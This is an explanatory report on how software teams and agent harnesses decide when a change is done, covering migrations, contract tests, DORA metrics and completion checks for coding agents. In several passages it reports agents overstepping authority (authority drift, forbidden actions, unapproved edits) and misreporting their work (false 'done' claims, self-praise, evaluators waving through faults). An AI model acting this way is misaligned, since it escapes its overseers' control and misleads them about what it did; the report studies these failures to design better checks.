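Researchers find human omissions only if somebody noticed them and recorded a second fix. A hidden test finds an agent's omission immediately, even if no real user would have run into it for years. This also makes people look better than they would under a benchmark's rules.

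The choice of tasks, however, favors the developers. An and colleagues counted every bug fix they could identify, and developers finished most of them within a day. WideSWE deliberately selects demanding changes across several repositories. A programmer who needs a second fix for 20% of ordinary bugs would not necessarily succeed on 80% of WideSWE's tasks.

WideSWE cannot supply the missing figure either. The developers' own solutions pass all its tests, but only because this was a requirement when the benchmark was built. Developers who started such a change and forgot the second repository do not appear in it.

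Breaking-change rates are also hard to compare because studies use different units of measurement. Ochoa and colleagues list earlier studies with results from about 15% to 80%. The lowest figure is a share of individual changes, while the highest is a share of whole releases, which can contain many changes. The 3.45% that Ferdous and colleagues found for agents is a share of changed files, so it does not show that agents are six times safer than the Java developers, whose rate was 22%.

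Most of the human data are also old. The records from Maven Central end in 2018 and those from npm in early 2020, before coding agents existed. This makes them a useful baseline for work done without AI, but testing and release practices have changed since then.

Comparisons between people and agents are more reliable when the same judges or tools examine both kinds of work. Ferdous and colleagues did this for breaking changes, though the human pull requests they studied were much larger than the agents'. In METR's blind review, maintainers accepted human changes twice as often as agents' changes. This is the best evidence so far that people's work was closer to finished, at least up to late 2025, but some rejections were over style or plain errors rather than unfinished work. To isolate unfinished work, researchers could give experienced engineers the same requests and workspaces as the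 agents in WideSWE, and grade what they submit before anyone else reviews it.

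## Which release practices count a change as done only when its users have it?

People forget about the programs that depend on their code often enough that software teams have developed practices for catching the omission before users do. Each practice is in effect a rule for when a team may call a change finished. The rules differ mainly in whether the author's own component, the programs that call it, or the customer's task has to work by then.

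### One definition for the whole product

Scrum is a common way of organising a team's work into sprints of up to a month. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020), its official rules, requires each addition to a product to be usable and to work with all earlier additions. An addition counts only if it meets the Definition of Done, a formal description of the quality the product requires. If it doesn't, the team may not release it or show it at the sprint's review meeting, and the item goes back on the list of future work.

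If the whole shop is one product, the agent's rename fails this test because the website no longer works with the orders service. But the orders team might regard its service as a separate product. Its definition of done could require a review, passing tests and a deployment, and the rename would satisfy all three. The guide requires teams that work on one product to share one definition, which helps only if the orders and web teams agree that they share a product.

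A team may also limit its definition of done to what it can do alone. The *Definition of Done* page of LeSS (Large-Scale Scrum, a version of Scrum for several teams) calls everything else that shipping requires "undone work". This might include user documentation, if the technical writers belong to another group. Undone work piles up until just before the release, when it causes delay and risk, so LeSS expects teams to extend their definitions over time. At the shop, the support team's instructions would probably be undone work.

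Even a definition of done that covers everything needed for shipping requires only that customers could use the result. *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack* (Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland, 2025) therefore distinguishes "Output Done", when the work is fit to deliver, from "Outcome Done", when observable evidence shows that it has helped somebody. The pack recommends choosing the evidence before the work starts, to avoid a biased reading of the results. The shop could count how many customers open the address form and save a correction, or how many parcels still go to an outdated address. These figures take weeks to collect, so they are better for judging the manager's request than for deciding when a programmer can move on to another task.

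### Expand and contract

A definition of done describes where a change should end up, but not how to get there without breaking anything. Hodgson (2023) points out that many systems can't be stopped and changed all at once, because nobody can update every mobile app, open web page and outside client at the same moment. If a team tries this and fails, it also has to undo the attempt under pressure, including any changes to the stored data.

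The alternative is expand-and-contract migration, also known as parallel change. Developers add the new structure beside the old one, move the clients across, and only then remove the old one. In the shop, this takes five steps:

1. **Add the new field.** The service gets a four-part `delivery_address` next to the existing `address`. No client reads it yet, so they all work as before.
2. **Write both fields.** When an address arrives in four parts, the service stores them and also joins them into one line for `address`. Older orders, and new ones from clients that still send a single line, need a program or a person to split the address.
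3. **Move each client.** The web team switches its pages to the new field and adds a form for correcting it. The app and the billing export follow, and the support team gets new instructions.
4. **Watch use of the old field fall to zero.** Any program that still relies on `address` needs to move before the next step.
5. **Remove the old field.** The orders team deletes `address` and the code that kept it up to date.

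Microsoft (2026) describes a similar case, in which `FirstName` and `LastName` columns replace a database's `Name` column. The new columns start out optional because existing rows have no values for them, so requiring values immediately would turn a harmless addition into a migration problem.

The job is done at different times for different people:

| Who | When the job is done for them |
|---|---|
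| Website customers | When they can correct an address with the new form (step 3) |
| App customers | When they have installed a version with the form (step 3) |
| Support staff | When their instructions match what they see on the screen (step 3) |
| Billing team | When the export reads the new field and still produces correct invoices (step 3) |
| Orders team | When it has removed the old field and nothing has broken (step 5) |

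Writing both fields lets the website change before the old app and the billing export do. A correction made on the website also reaches the old `address`, so the app and the export still get the right address. Writing both fields also makes it easier to go back to the previous version of the service, which would still find the data it expects.

Step 4 is hard when the service always sends the complete order, because its logs record who fetched an order but not which fields they read. The shop could require clients to name the fields they want, or it could offer the new format at a separate address and count requests to the old one. Microservice API Patterns calls the second arrangement "Two in Production", in which existing customers stay on the old version and migrate later.

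The shop also has to watch the logs for long enough. A nightly export will show up within a day, but a program that prepares the annual accounts may not run for months. The shop could finally find the warehouse contractor's script in these logs, if requests identify the caller.

According to Liquibase, a company that sells tools for database changes, developers can deploy and verify each phase separately, and the migration phase can last as long as the slowest client needs. Meanwhile, the team must maintain two copies of the same information, which can stop matching if one write succeeds and the other fails. Teams may be tempted to skip the last step because customers see no benefit from it. Skipping it can be costly, as Knight Capital found after leaving its unused Power Peg code in place.

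The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2021) recommended expand-and-contract for APIs but saw little use of it for them. Although developers already knew the method from databases and code, Thoughtworks found complicated version schemes and breaking changes instead.

### Tests that belong to the clients

The shop could learn which clients depend on `address` before changing anything if each dependency were recorded in a form that a computer can check. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) illustrates this with a service that searches a product catalogue. Two programs use the service, one for marketing and one at an outside reseller. Both need each product's number, name and price, and the marketing program also needs the manufacturer. Neither uses the field showing whether a product is in stock, which the service fills in by making a resource-intensive request to an old inventory system.

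The service's owners would like to drop the stock field. But both clients check every search result against a complete description of its format, so they would reject a result without the field even though neither uses it. Robinson recommends that each client check only the parts it uses, and that its owners give these checks to the service's team to run as tests of the service. The tests would show that the team can safely remove the stock field, but that removing the price would break both clients.

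At the shop, the web team would supply a test that every order has an `address` containing one line of text, and the billing team would supply its own test. The agent's rename would have failed both tests before anyone merged it, and the failures would have shown which teams to talk to. The client teams have to keep control of these tests. The agent could rewrite the service's own test of `address`, but only the web team can say that the website no longer needs the field.

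Robinson says a spreadsheet of expectations may be enough of a contract at first, while automated tests can check the expectations with every build and more sophisticated systems can check live messages. Contracts also help the service's owners negotiate, because they can see which client is holding up a change and offer its team a reason to update it.

Contract tests work best inside one company or a closed group whose members know one another. The contractor's script would have no test if nobody at the shop knew about it, and the support team does not write tests. Robinson also warns that clients' demands can pull a service away from its purpose, and that "a breaking change is still a breaking change" even when everyone expects it.

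Contract testing also adds training and maintenance work. Microsoft's *Consumer-driven Contract Testing (CDC)* notes that teams have to learn to use an extra layer of tests and should not use it to check a client's internal logic. A contract test can confirm that the website will receive an address in the right form, but checking that the customer sees it requires a test of the website itself.

### Who has to move the clients?

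Once the shop knows which clients will break, somebody has to change them. Companies often set a deadline and leave the work to the clients' owners. Software Architect Handbook's *Churn Rule*, which quotes from Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of a team that has built a new Widget component, whose leads announce that they will delete the old one on 15 August and that everyone must have converted by then. This can work in a small organisation but soon fails as teams depend on more components and on one another.

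Google's book suggests recognising such policies by imagining the organisation growing by a factor of 10 or 100 and asking whether each engineer's share of the work would grow too. A team that relies on four shared components, each replaced every two years, has two migrations a year. If it relies on 40, it has 20 migrations a year, and its own projects have to wait.

Google's Churn Rule therefore requires the team that makes a change to either move its internal users to the new version itself or update the old version without breaking their code. Under this rule, the orders team is not finished while the web team still has a conversion to do. The orders team can either edit the website and the export itself or keep `address`.

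The rule also gives the orders team a reason to avoid changes that aren't worth the trouble, since it now has to do the work they create. Its weakness is that the people who know how a client works are usually on the client's team. This Time Self-Hosted (2023), an engineer's blog, describes migrations as reactive work that requires understanding how each internal customer uses the product and puts systems in active use at risk. Moving the work to another team does not remove these difficulties, and the web team would still have to explain its code and review the changes.

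Ideally, clients don't notice a migration. Google SRE's *Client-Transparent Migrations* is an interview about large migrations of this kind, and Google SRE's definition of managing infrastructure changes includes reducing the pain for affected teams and customers. The Churn Rule, however, covers only internal users. The shop cannot edit the contractor's script or install a new app on a customer's phone, so it has to keep the old field working for those clients or agree with them on a date for removing it.

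### Releasing to a few users first

All the practices so far are meant to find problems before a change reaches customers. Teams use staged releases because they expect some problems to get through and want to limit how many people are affected. In a canary release, the team first gives the new version to a small share of users, then extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. In a blue/green deployment, the team prepares a second complete copy of the system, switches users to it, and keeps the old copy so that it can switch them back.

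Old and new versions therefore run at the same time, or one may have to replace the other at short notice. Open Practice Library's *Expand and Contract Pattern* (2020) points out that neighbouring components may then need backward compatibility. If half of the shop's servers wrote only `delivery_address` while the other half still read `address`, some customers would see their address disappear and reappear as they reloaded the page. A staged release of the plain rename would expose fewer people to the problem, but the shop would need the expand-and-contract steps to avoid it.

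During a staged release, the shop should also measure the share of order pages that show an address, as well as the number of crashes, because a page with a blank address may load without any error. Suppose customers view 10,000 order pages an hour and the new version serves 1% of them. If every address is missing, about 100 pages will have a blank one in the first hour, and the problem will be obvious. If the new version drops the postcode on only one order in 1,000, the error will appear about once every ten hours.

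Some failures won't occur during a short trial. The billing export runs at night, so a canary release that looks healthy from ten until noon doesn't show whether invoices are correct. The shop would have to keep the release small until the export has run and somebody has checked its output, or run the export on test orders.

Checks after deployment can also miss a connection between systems that nobody knew about. LeadDev published an engineer's account of a team that insisted its new service could not have caused an outage elsewhere. When the team rolled the service back, the failed system recovered immediately, although nobody ever satisfactorily explained why. A quick way to undo a change is valuable because it can help users before anyone understands the fault.

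### What the DORA metrics count

Many companies use metrics from DORA to measure how well their releases are going. According to RedMonk (2025), the name originally stood for DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that surveyed software teams for over a decade and whose assets Google acquired in 2018. Thomas (2024), in *NBA37*, explains that two of DORA's four best-known metrics measure throughput (how quickly changes get through) and the other two measure stability.

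| Metric | What it measures | When the count or clock stops | What it would miss at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code to running it in production | At deployment | The website has no form for the new field |
| Deployment frequency | How often a team deploys | At deployment | None of the deployments helps a customer |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need urgent repair | When somebody has to intervene | Invoices go out blank and nobody notices |
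| Recovery time | Time needed to recover from a failed deployment | When the service works again | Customers still can't correct an address |

Lead time and deployment frequency count a change as delivered once it is running. If the shop migrates in five deployments, each an hour after its commit, its lead time is one hour. The customer who asked to correct an address may have waited six weeks, but none of the four metrics measures that delay.

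The stability metrics are closer to what users experience, because a failed deployment usually means something stopped working for them. The blank order pages would count as a failed deployment if the shop had to roll back the rename. But a feature that never reaches its users causes no failure, so a team could have excellent results on all four metrics without fulfilling the manager's request.

In KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026), DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, recommends measuring each application or service instead of a whole organisation, and improving the underlying conditions instead of trying to improve the metrics directly. Separate measurements make it easier to see where a problem is. But they can also hide a neglected client, because the orders service may have a perfect record while the website's team logs the incident as its own. To avoid this,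 the shop would need to trace each failure back to the change that caused it.

### What DORA found about AI

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), the first DORA report under its new title, drew on nearly 5,000 responses from technology professionals to a survey run from 13 June to 21 July 2025, and on more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Of the respondents, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive.

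According to Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*, the report found that greater AI use went with higher throughput, but often with lower stability too. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and problems. Without a good foundation, according to the report, local productivity gains are often "lost to downstream chaos". Something similar happens when the orders service is ready in an hour but three other teams spend the next day repairing their programs.

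Harvey told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement". The researchers expressed it in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, for example, would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The results differed significantly from those of 2024, but DORA had changed how it measured them, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

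*AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) reports that AI adoption improved performance in teams with a strong focus on their users and harmed it in teams without one. This is the most relevant of the findings to unfinished work, and it fits the idea that faster coding helps only if somebody checks what the customer ends up with. However, the survey covered teams' priorities and results in general and did not track whether individual changes reached users.

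Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA announced around the start of September that it would skip its 2026 survey and report, because it wanted to work faster than a yearly cycle allows and do more qualitative and observational research. DORA published a separate report in May on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), that report describes productivity falling during the first one to three months and then rising.

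The timing is unfortunate because the 2025 survey contains little about agents. In the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the journalist Jennifer Riggins notes that 61% of developers in that survey had never interacted with an AI agent. Most of the AI use they reported must therefore have been something else, such as asking a chatbot for help or accepting suggestions in an editor.

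Since then, some companies have begun making far more changes. Riggins quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. If one change in 1,000 needed an urgent repair, that growth would raise the number of repairs from two or three a day to over 30, even if the average change were no worse.

For the same reason, users can have a worse experience even when the change failure rate stays the same. If a company deploys 200 times a month, 5% of the deployments fail, and each failure lasts an hour, its users have ten hours of trouble a month. If it doubles its deployments, they have 20 hours, unless the company halves either the failure rate or the recovery time. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to this kind of growth by changing its testing,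 its monitoring and its capacity to roll back releases.

### How good is the evidence?

DORA's findings are correlations between answers people gave about their own work. Heavy AI use might cause instability, but pressure to release quickly might also lead companies both to adopt more AI and to take more risks, with or without AI. Respondents who like AI may judge its effects generously, and a developer on the orders team may never hear about the invoices the team broke. Google Cloud encourages teams to replicate DORA's findings and use them as hypotheses for their own experiments, and the findings don't justify much more than that.

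The evidence for the individual practices is mainly engineers' experience and reasoning, though the reasoning is sometimes strong. Removing an old field cannot break any client if no client uses it, so teams don't need a survey to justify waiting until its use reaches zero. It is uncertain whether teams measure that use correctly and finish the migration. Similarly, a canary release that serves 1% of customers limits the immediate harm to those customers, as long as the new version does not damage data that all customers share.

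The study of JavaScript packages by Venturini and colleagues gives contract tests some indirect support. It found hundreds of breaks by running clients' own tests against changed dependencies. This shows that such tests can detect real breaks, but it doesn't show how many a company would avoid by running them before each release. A company with many services could find out by adding contract tests to them in random order and comparing how often clients break before and after.

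The evidence for Google's rule and for a shared Definition of Done is weaker. Google's engineers have extensive experience with large migrations, but few companies have their tools or scale, and the book says that Google's experience will probably not match the reader's. The effect of Scrum's definition presumably depends on what a team writes in it, since a definition that covered only the orders service would not have protected the website.

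### Merging unfinished work on purpose

"Done only when users have it" would be a bad rule for deciding when to merge code. The shop would have to keep the service, the website, the app and the export in one huge change until everything was ready. Reviewers would struggle to read it, other people's work would conflict with it, and the release would be the kind of all-at-once change that Hodgson warns against.

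Small steps are easier to review and to undo. According to Sev's summary of the 2025 DORA report, teams working in small batches had less friction and better product performance, and frequent commits and reliable rollbacks protect them when AI-generated code breaks something. This is another correlation, and well-run teams may simply be more likely to work this way. Still, it makes sense that small batches would help, because a developer looking for a fault has less to search in 30 changed lines than in 3,000.

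An incomplete step is safe to merge if every existing client still works afterwards. The agent's rename and the addition of `delivery_address` both leave most of the job unfinished, but only the addition meets this condition. If the agent had added the field, kept `address` and listed the clients that still had to move, customers would have noticed nothing wrong and the manager would have known what remained.

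Someone also has to be responsible for the remaining steps. Otherwise, the shop may end up with two address fields, no form on the website and several merged changes that all look like progress. Scrum's rules allow this outcome if each step is a separate item that meets the Definition of Done. The shop could close each item once it is merged and deployed, but keep the manager's original request open until a customer has corrected an address.

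## What makes an agent finish the job, and when should it stop short?

In the simplest harness, the agent decides when to stop, so the manager's request stays open only if something outside the agent keeps it open. Companies and researchers have suggested several ways to do this. A few of these methods have measured effects, but most are supported only by a demonstration or an argument.

### Lists that start with every feature failing

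Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness for programming jobs too long for one session. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the first agent turns the request into a list of features (more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website) and marks them all as failing, but writes no real code. In later sessions, agents read the earlier notes, work on a feature, commit the code and update the notes. A summary by ericfode, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that the list includes test steps, which the agent carries out in an automated browser as a user would.

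With such a list, a feature counts as unfinished until a test shows otherwise. One line of the shop's list could read "a customer can correct an address on the website", and passing tests in the orders service would not be enough to mark it finished. But the list helps only with the work it includes. If the first agent overlooks the billing export, later agents can complete every line and still leave the invoices blank.

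### A second agent that uses the product

In that design, the agent that builds a feature also tests it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is obviously mediocre to a person. The harness described in its *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) therefore uses three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the product, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and checks its API and database. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on what "done" means. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

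Anthropic's engineer had Claude Opus 4.5 build this program with and without the harness. Without it, the program looked reasonable, but the game characters did not respond to the controls because part of the code was not properly connected. With it, the game was playable, though the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much. That run also had a planner and a much longer specification, so this one comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

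The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with his or her own and rewriting its instructions. According to Anthropic, tuning an evaluator this way is still much easier than teaching a generator to criticise its own work.

With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator test the product only after the generator had built it. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator reported that users could not move clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. Both features appeared to exist, but neither was usable. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model cannot do the job reliably alone.

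Other parts of a harness can also become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's earlier harness gave it a fresh context and a set of notes. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the case to show how assumptions built into a harness become outdated. The case also supports the conjecture that nearing the context limit makes agents stop too soon, at least for one model.

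### Conditions that the agent cannot waive

Some coding tools now let users set the condition for stopping. In Claude Code, the user writes a condition with the `/goal` command, and a separate, smaller model checks it after every turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, that model can decide that the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent has to continue and receives the model's reason as guidance.

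The smaller model cannot run commands or open files, so it has access only to what appears in the conversation. If the shop's manager sets the goal "customers can correct their address", a confident statement from the agent might be enough for the model to count the goal as met, since confident language also misled Advani's judges. A better goal would require a named browser test to pass and its output to appear in the conversation.

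A stop hook is stricter because it can run the user's own script whenever the agent tries to finish. The shop's script could open the website, correct an address and check the database. If the script ends with exit code 2, the agent must keep working. A similar hook can stop an agent from marking an item on its task list as completed.

Even this check has gaps. According to Anthropic, the agent can stop if the script is missing or returns exit code 1, the usual signal that a program has failed. The turn also ends after the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row, although the count restarts whenever the agent uses a tool. This limit prevents endless loops, but a run can end with the condition unmet.

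OpenAI's Codex has a `/goal` command too, but according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex itself uses the goal to decide whether the task is complete. The agent gets a clearer target, but no independent check that it has finished.

Stripe leaves less to the model. Its internal coding agents, called minions, follow a program in which some steps are ordinary code, so an agent cannot skip the style checks or fail to submit its changes for testing. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an agent whose changes fail the company's tests gets one chance to repair them. After the second round of tests, the work goes back to a person. Stripe chose this limit because each round takes time and money, and it expects diminishing returns from more. People review all the minions' changes, and Stripe merges more than 1,300 of them a week.

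### What extra checks gain and cost

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) provides better measurements, comparing several checks on two benchmarks, labelled TB and SWE. Some of the checks are completion gates, which intervene when the agent tries to finish. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the success rate.

| Check | TB | SWE |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to inspect its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
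| The agent has to run and check its work | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| The harness rejects the agent's claim to be finished | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| A message in the user's role rejects the claim | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The same kind of rejection, triggered earlier | +6.0 | +6.2 |

The rejections helped most, but they raised the cost of a run by 48% to 76%. Asking the agent to review its work helped little, as in BOBA. A gate gives the agent another chance to fix its work, but the agent still has to find the fault and avoid damaging what was right. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* therefore advises against self-checking at the end and recommends reminders after each edit, including to look at the displayed page and try its controls.

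Feedback about a real failure is more useful than a general request to check. In BOBA, a round of repair after each failed request helped agents complete more chains. This requires someone to know that a request failed, which BOBA determined with hidden tests. Another possible remedy, a separate run for each repository, made no clear difference to success on WideSWE.

Extra checking can also waste effort on work that is already right. *Termination Lag* (2026) covers five models and three benchmarks. In successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the agent had first produced a correct patch. The agents spent most of these steps on verification and exploration, and some of their later edits broke the fix.

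Agents were also bad at recognising when their fix already worked. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked an agent at its first passing test whether it would submit, and it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch would already have passed the hidden tests. Telling the agent to submit as soon as the fix worked cut costs by 8.4%. A fixed rule that counted passing tests saved more. In one harness, it cut costs by 54.2% and lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, while a separate judge using the same model cut costs by 32.5% and lowered the success rate by 2.3 points.

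These results and the evidence that agents stop too soon can both be true, although they seem to conflict. An agent may keep repeating one kind of test on a correct patch, and that kind of test may also miss the fault in an incorrect one. The shop's agent could run the orders service's tests 20 more times without learning anything about the website. Opening one order page would cost less and reveal the problem. For the same reason, a rule that stops the agent after a few passing tests would save money on an isolated bug but do harm in the shop's case.

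### Evidence for each claim

The next three proposals specify what evidence a team should require before it closes a job. They have had much less testing than the checks above.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how agents plan, write, review and release changes at MewDesign, the company behind a commercial design product. A change there moves forward through evidence gates. The company lists in advance the claims that somebody has to prove, and each piece of evidence records the claim, the item checked, its version, the checker, the result and the time. The rule for closing a change is:

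for every required claim, there is a record with that claim, the current version and the result "pass"

Pang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a deployment hook, a web address that a program calls to start a release. When the hook returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success, it has accepted the request. The new version may still fail to start, or the old one may keep serving customers. At MewDesign, a deployment service once accepted a request before the running version had changed. The company now requires evidence from a system other than the deployment service showing which version is running and whether it is healthy.

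Passing tests, a successful build and the server's version number would each support a different claim about the shop, but none could replace a browser test in which a customer corrects an address.

The version in each record matters because a later edit can make an earlier test result invalid. In one MewDesign release, the team had already verified a test version when a review led to a new commit. The old approval and evidence no longer counted, and an agent refused to proceed because the available test results were for an earlier version of the code.

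Strict gates also cause delays. A person approved that change's plan at 05:59, but the system did not accept the message because it contained extra words. The exact phrase arrived at 08:03. The change took almost nine hours to go from plan to verified test release, including time spent waiting for people.

Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from three days in July 2026. Five changes reached the last gate before a test release, where three went ahead and two stopped. This shows that the method can work in one company and can stop a change. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the method leaves fewer jobs unfinished. All the researchers work for MewDesign.

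### Receipts that somebody else checks

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim that needs evidence. Each task comes with a definition of done, and the agent attaches its evidence to a completion receipt. An independent verifier checks the evidence against the definition. If the evidence falls short, the task stays open as a residual obligation and the agent may try again. The failed receipt stays on record, and after a set number of failures the system passes the task to a person.

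Salas tested this on an invented case in which a company takes on a new supplier. A small language model, Phi-4, planned six tasks and reviewed its own plan. One completion claim, about a data-processing agreement, lacked the required evidence. The workflow accepted the claim and closed the case in all three runs without the verifier, but left the task open in all three runs with it. In a second test, the system reported what was missing, received a countersigned agreement and then closed the case.

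The self-review had produced a complete plan, so the experiment separates planning the work from proving that it happened. But Salas wrote both the case and the rule that caught the missing evidence, so the verifier was almost certain to succeed. It is also unclear how often a stronger model would make the unsupported claim.

A related rule, which checks whether a set of documents is complete enough for a decision, did badly on a harder test. Salas applied it to 30 sets prepared separately from the rule. It blocked all 23 that reviewers considered incomplete, but also all seven that they considered complete. After Salas revised how the system interpreted the documents, it still let through only three of 20 complete sets. At the shop, a gate like this would block true reports of "done" along with false ones, and employees would soon look for a way around it.

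The method also uses more model calls. In a separate experiment on choosing which policies apply to a decision, Salas's system made 1.40 or 1.73 times as many calls as a simpler one, depending on the version. But it can save work when a requirement changes. When a new privacy rule affected one of the six supplier tasks, the system repeated only that task, while the comparison workflow, which had no record of what depended on the rule, repeated all six.

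### Acceptance by each affected owner

A verifier can confirm that an invoice contains an address, but somebody still has to decide whether the invoice is acceptable. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) separates checking from acceptance. An agent's finished work is only a candidate. It becomes eligible once it has passed the engineering checks and has enough evidence to support it. It is accepted when everyone with authority over an affected area agrees to take on the remaining risk.

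Their example is also an order system. It marks orders as cancelled both when a customer cancels and when a payment times out, and the company wants a separate status, "expired", for the second case. An agent can write this change quickly, but a payment might still succeed just after the order expires. Without evidence of what happens then, the change is not eligible, even if it passes all its ordinary tests.

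Suppose the evidence is there, and the person responsible for orders has accepted the change but the person responsible for payments has not. Wang and Liu call this state "Acceptance Pending". It describes many jobs better than "done", because the agent may have finished its work while the company still has to decide. In their framework, an agent cannot make that decision, because acceptance has to come from an identifiable person or institution.

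Wang and Liu present a theory but no experiment. The theory's main practical difficulty is that people can't review more work just because agents produce more. If ten agents each finish a change that needs a decision from the billing manager, she has ten decisions to make. The shop should therefore ask her only about changes that affect billing, and show her a sample invoice instead of code.

### A completion check for the orders service

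The three proposals can be combined into one check. For the address change, that check might look like this after the orders team has added the new field, kept the old one, and put the website's form on a test server.

| Affected party | Evidence required | Who accepts it | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders team | Tests pass on the version now running, and both address fields agree | Head of the orders team | Accepted |
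| Website customers | A test customer corrects an address in a browser, and the order page and database both show it | Head of the web team | Open: works on the test server, not yet released |
| App customers | The same test works in the new app, and the old app still shows addresses | Head of the app team | Open: new app not yet released |
| Billing team | The nightly export produces correct invoices for test orders | Billing manager | Open: waiting for her decision on the invoice layout |
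| Support staff | An employee finds an address using the new instructions | Head of support | Open: draft sent, no reply |
| Warehouse contractor | The contractor confirms that the script still works | Operations manager | Open: logs show an unknown caller, nobody has contacted its owner |

The agent can truthfully report that the orders service is finished, but the manager's request stays open until the other rows are accepted. If somebody edits the service again, the tests in the first row have to be rerun, because the earlier results apply to the old version.

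A stop hook could run the browser test and compare the invoices, but it could not make the billing manager reply. If the agent may stop only when every row is marked "accepted", it might message her repeatedly or change the export without waiting for her answer. The hook should therefore also let the agent stop when each remaining row lists the obstacle and the person who has to act next.

### When finishing would exceed the agent's authority

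Pang and colleagues call it authority drift when an agent takes a broad objective as permission to widen its task, change another worker's code or touch the live system. At the shop, an agent told to "make sure customers can correct their address" could edit the web team's repository, release the website and write to the contractor. Each step would help finish the job, but the manager may not have authorised any of them.

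Some benchmarks, such as ORGWorld, fail a run if the agent takes a prohibited action. Encouraging agents to try harder may not prevent such actions, since in CoworkerBench more reasoning reduced omissions much more than it reduced forbidden actions.

The harness can prevent some actions an agent shouldn't take. Stripe's agents, called minions, work on separate machines with no access to real customer data or live services, so the company can let them run without asking for confirmation. At MewDesign, agents can release changes to the test system, but only people can release them to customers. In Claude Code, setting a goal does not give the agent any new permissions. These limits protect systems better than they protect people, because an agent that is allowed to send email can still promise a contractor a release date.

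When the agent reaches something it may not do, it has three options:

| Policy | At the shop | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish within the authority given | Add the new field, keep the old one, and prepare a change for the web team to review | Progress without waiting | The agent misjudges what it may do |
| Ask | Ask the billing manager whether invoices can show several lines | The right person decides | Delay, interruptions and forgotten replies |
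| Stop and list what remains | Report the unknown caller in the logs to the operations manager | No unauthorised action | The agent leaves work that it could have done |

None of the studies here compares the three options directly, but the choice mostly depends on who owns the next step and whether somebody can undo it. Reading the website's code does no harm if the agent has access to it. A pull request is a useful middle option because the web team can reject it. An email to the contractor cannot be taken back.

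An agent could also combine these policies by asking the billing manager at the start, doing everything else while it waits, checking for her answer before it stops, and then listing what is still open. Asking early matters because an answer that arrives on the last day may require the agent to redo the export. Structured handoff notes like those Li and colleagues tested are a good model for the final list. Asking about every small step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the manager should say at the start which repositories the agent may change and whom it may contact.

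### Scoring an honest partial result

Most benchmarks give an agent little reason to admit that work remains. Suppose two agents finish the orders service but leave the website unchanged. One reports that the website still needs to be changed, and the other says the whole job is done. Both get the same partial score and a zero for full task success.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Mehta in which one model submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. The book recommends scoring submissions separately from verified solutions and adding tasks that test whether an agent can hold back.

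A simple scoring rule shows what would change the incentive. Let a correct "done" earn 1 point, an honest partial report earn h, and a false "done" cost c. If the agent thinks its work is complete with probability p, claiming success earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Claiming success is the better choice only when:

p > (h + c) ÷ (1 + c)

If both h and c are zero, the agent should claim success whenever it has any chance of being right. With h = 0.4 and c = 1, it should claim success only if it is more than 70% sure. If a false report would be very harmful and c is 5 instead, the threshold rises to 90%.

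The reward for a partial report must not be too easy to earn, or an agent could collect 0.4 points by stopping at the first difficulty. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) has a useful safeguard. Agents in that benchmark end a run by declaring the task complete or handing it to a person. An agent that hands over a task when it could have overcome the obstacle gets no credit for the ending. The final report gets a separate score and has to name the obstacle and cite evidence the agent saw during the run. A program checks the report by matching words, so it can't confirm everything in it. A tool like FaithDetector could compare the other claims with the log.

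The score should also count unauthorised actions. Otherwise, an agent that edits the website without permission would outscore one that prepares the change and waits. An agent can also give a correct answer while misreporting facts or exceeding its authority. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that coding agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded the agent's authority.
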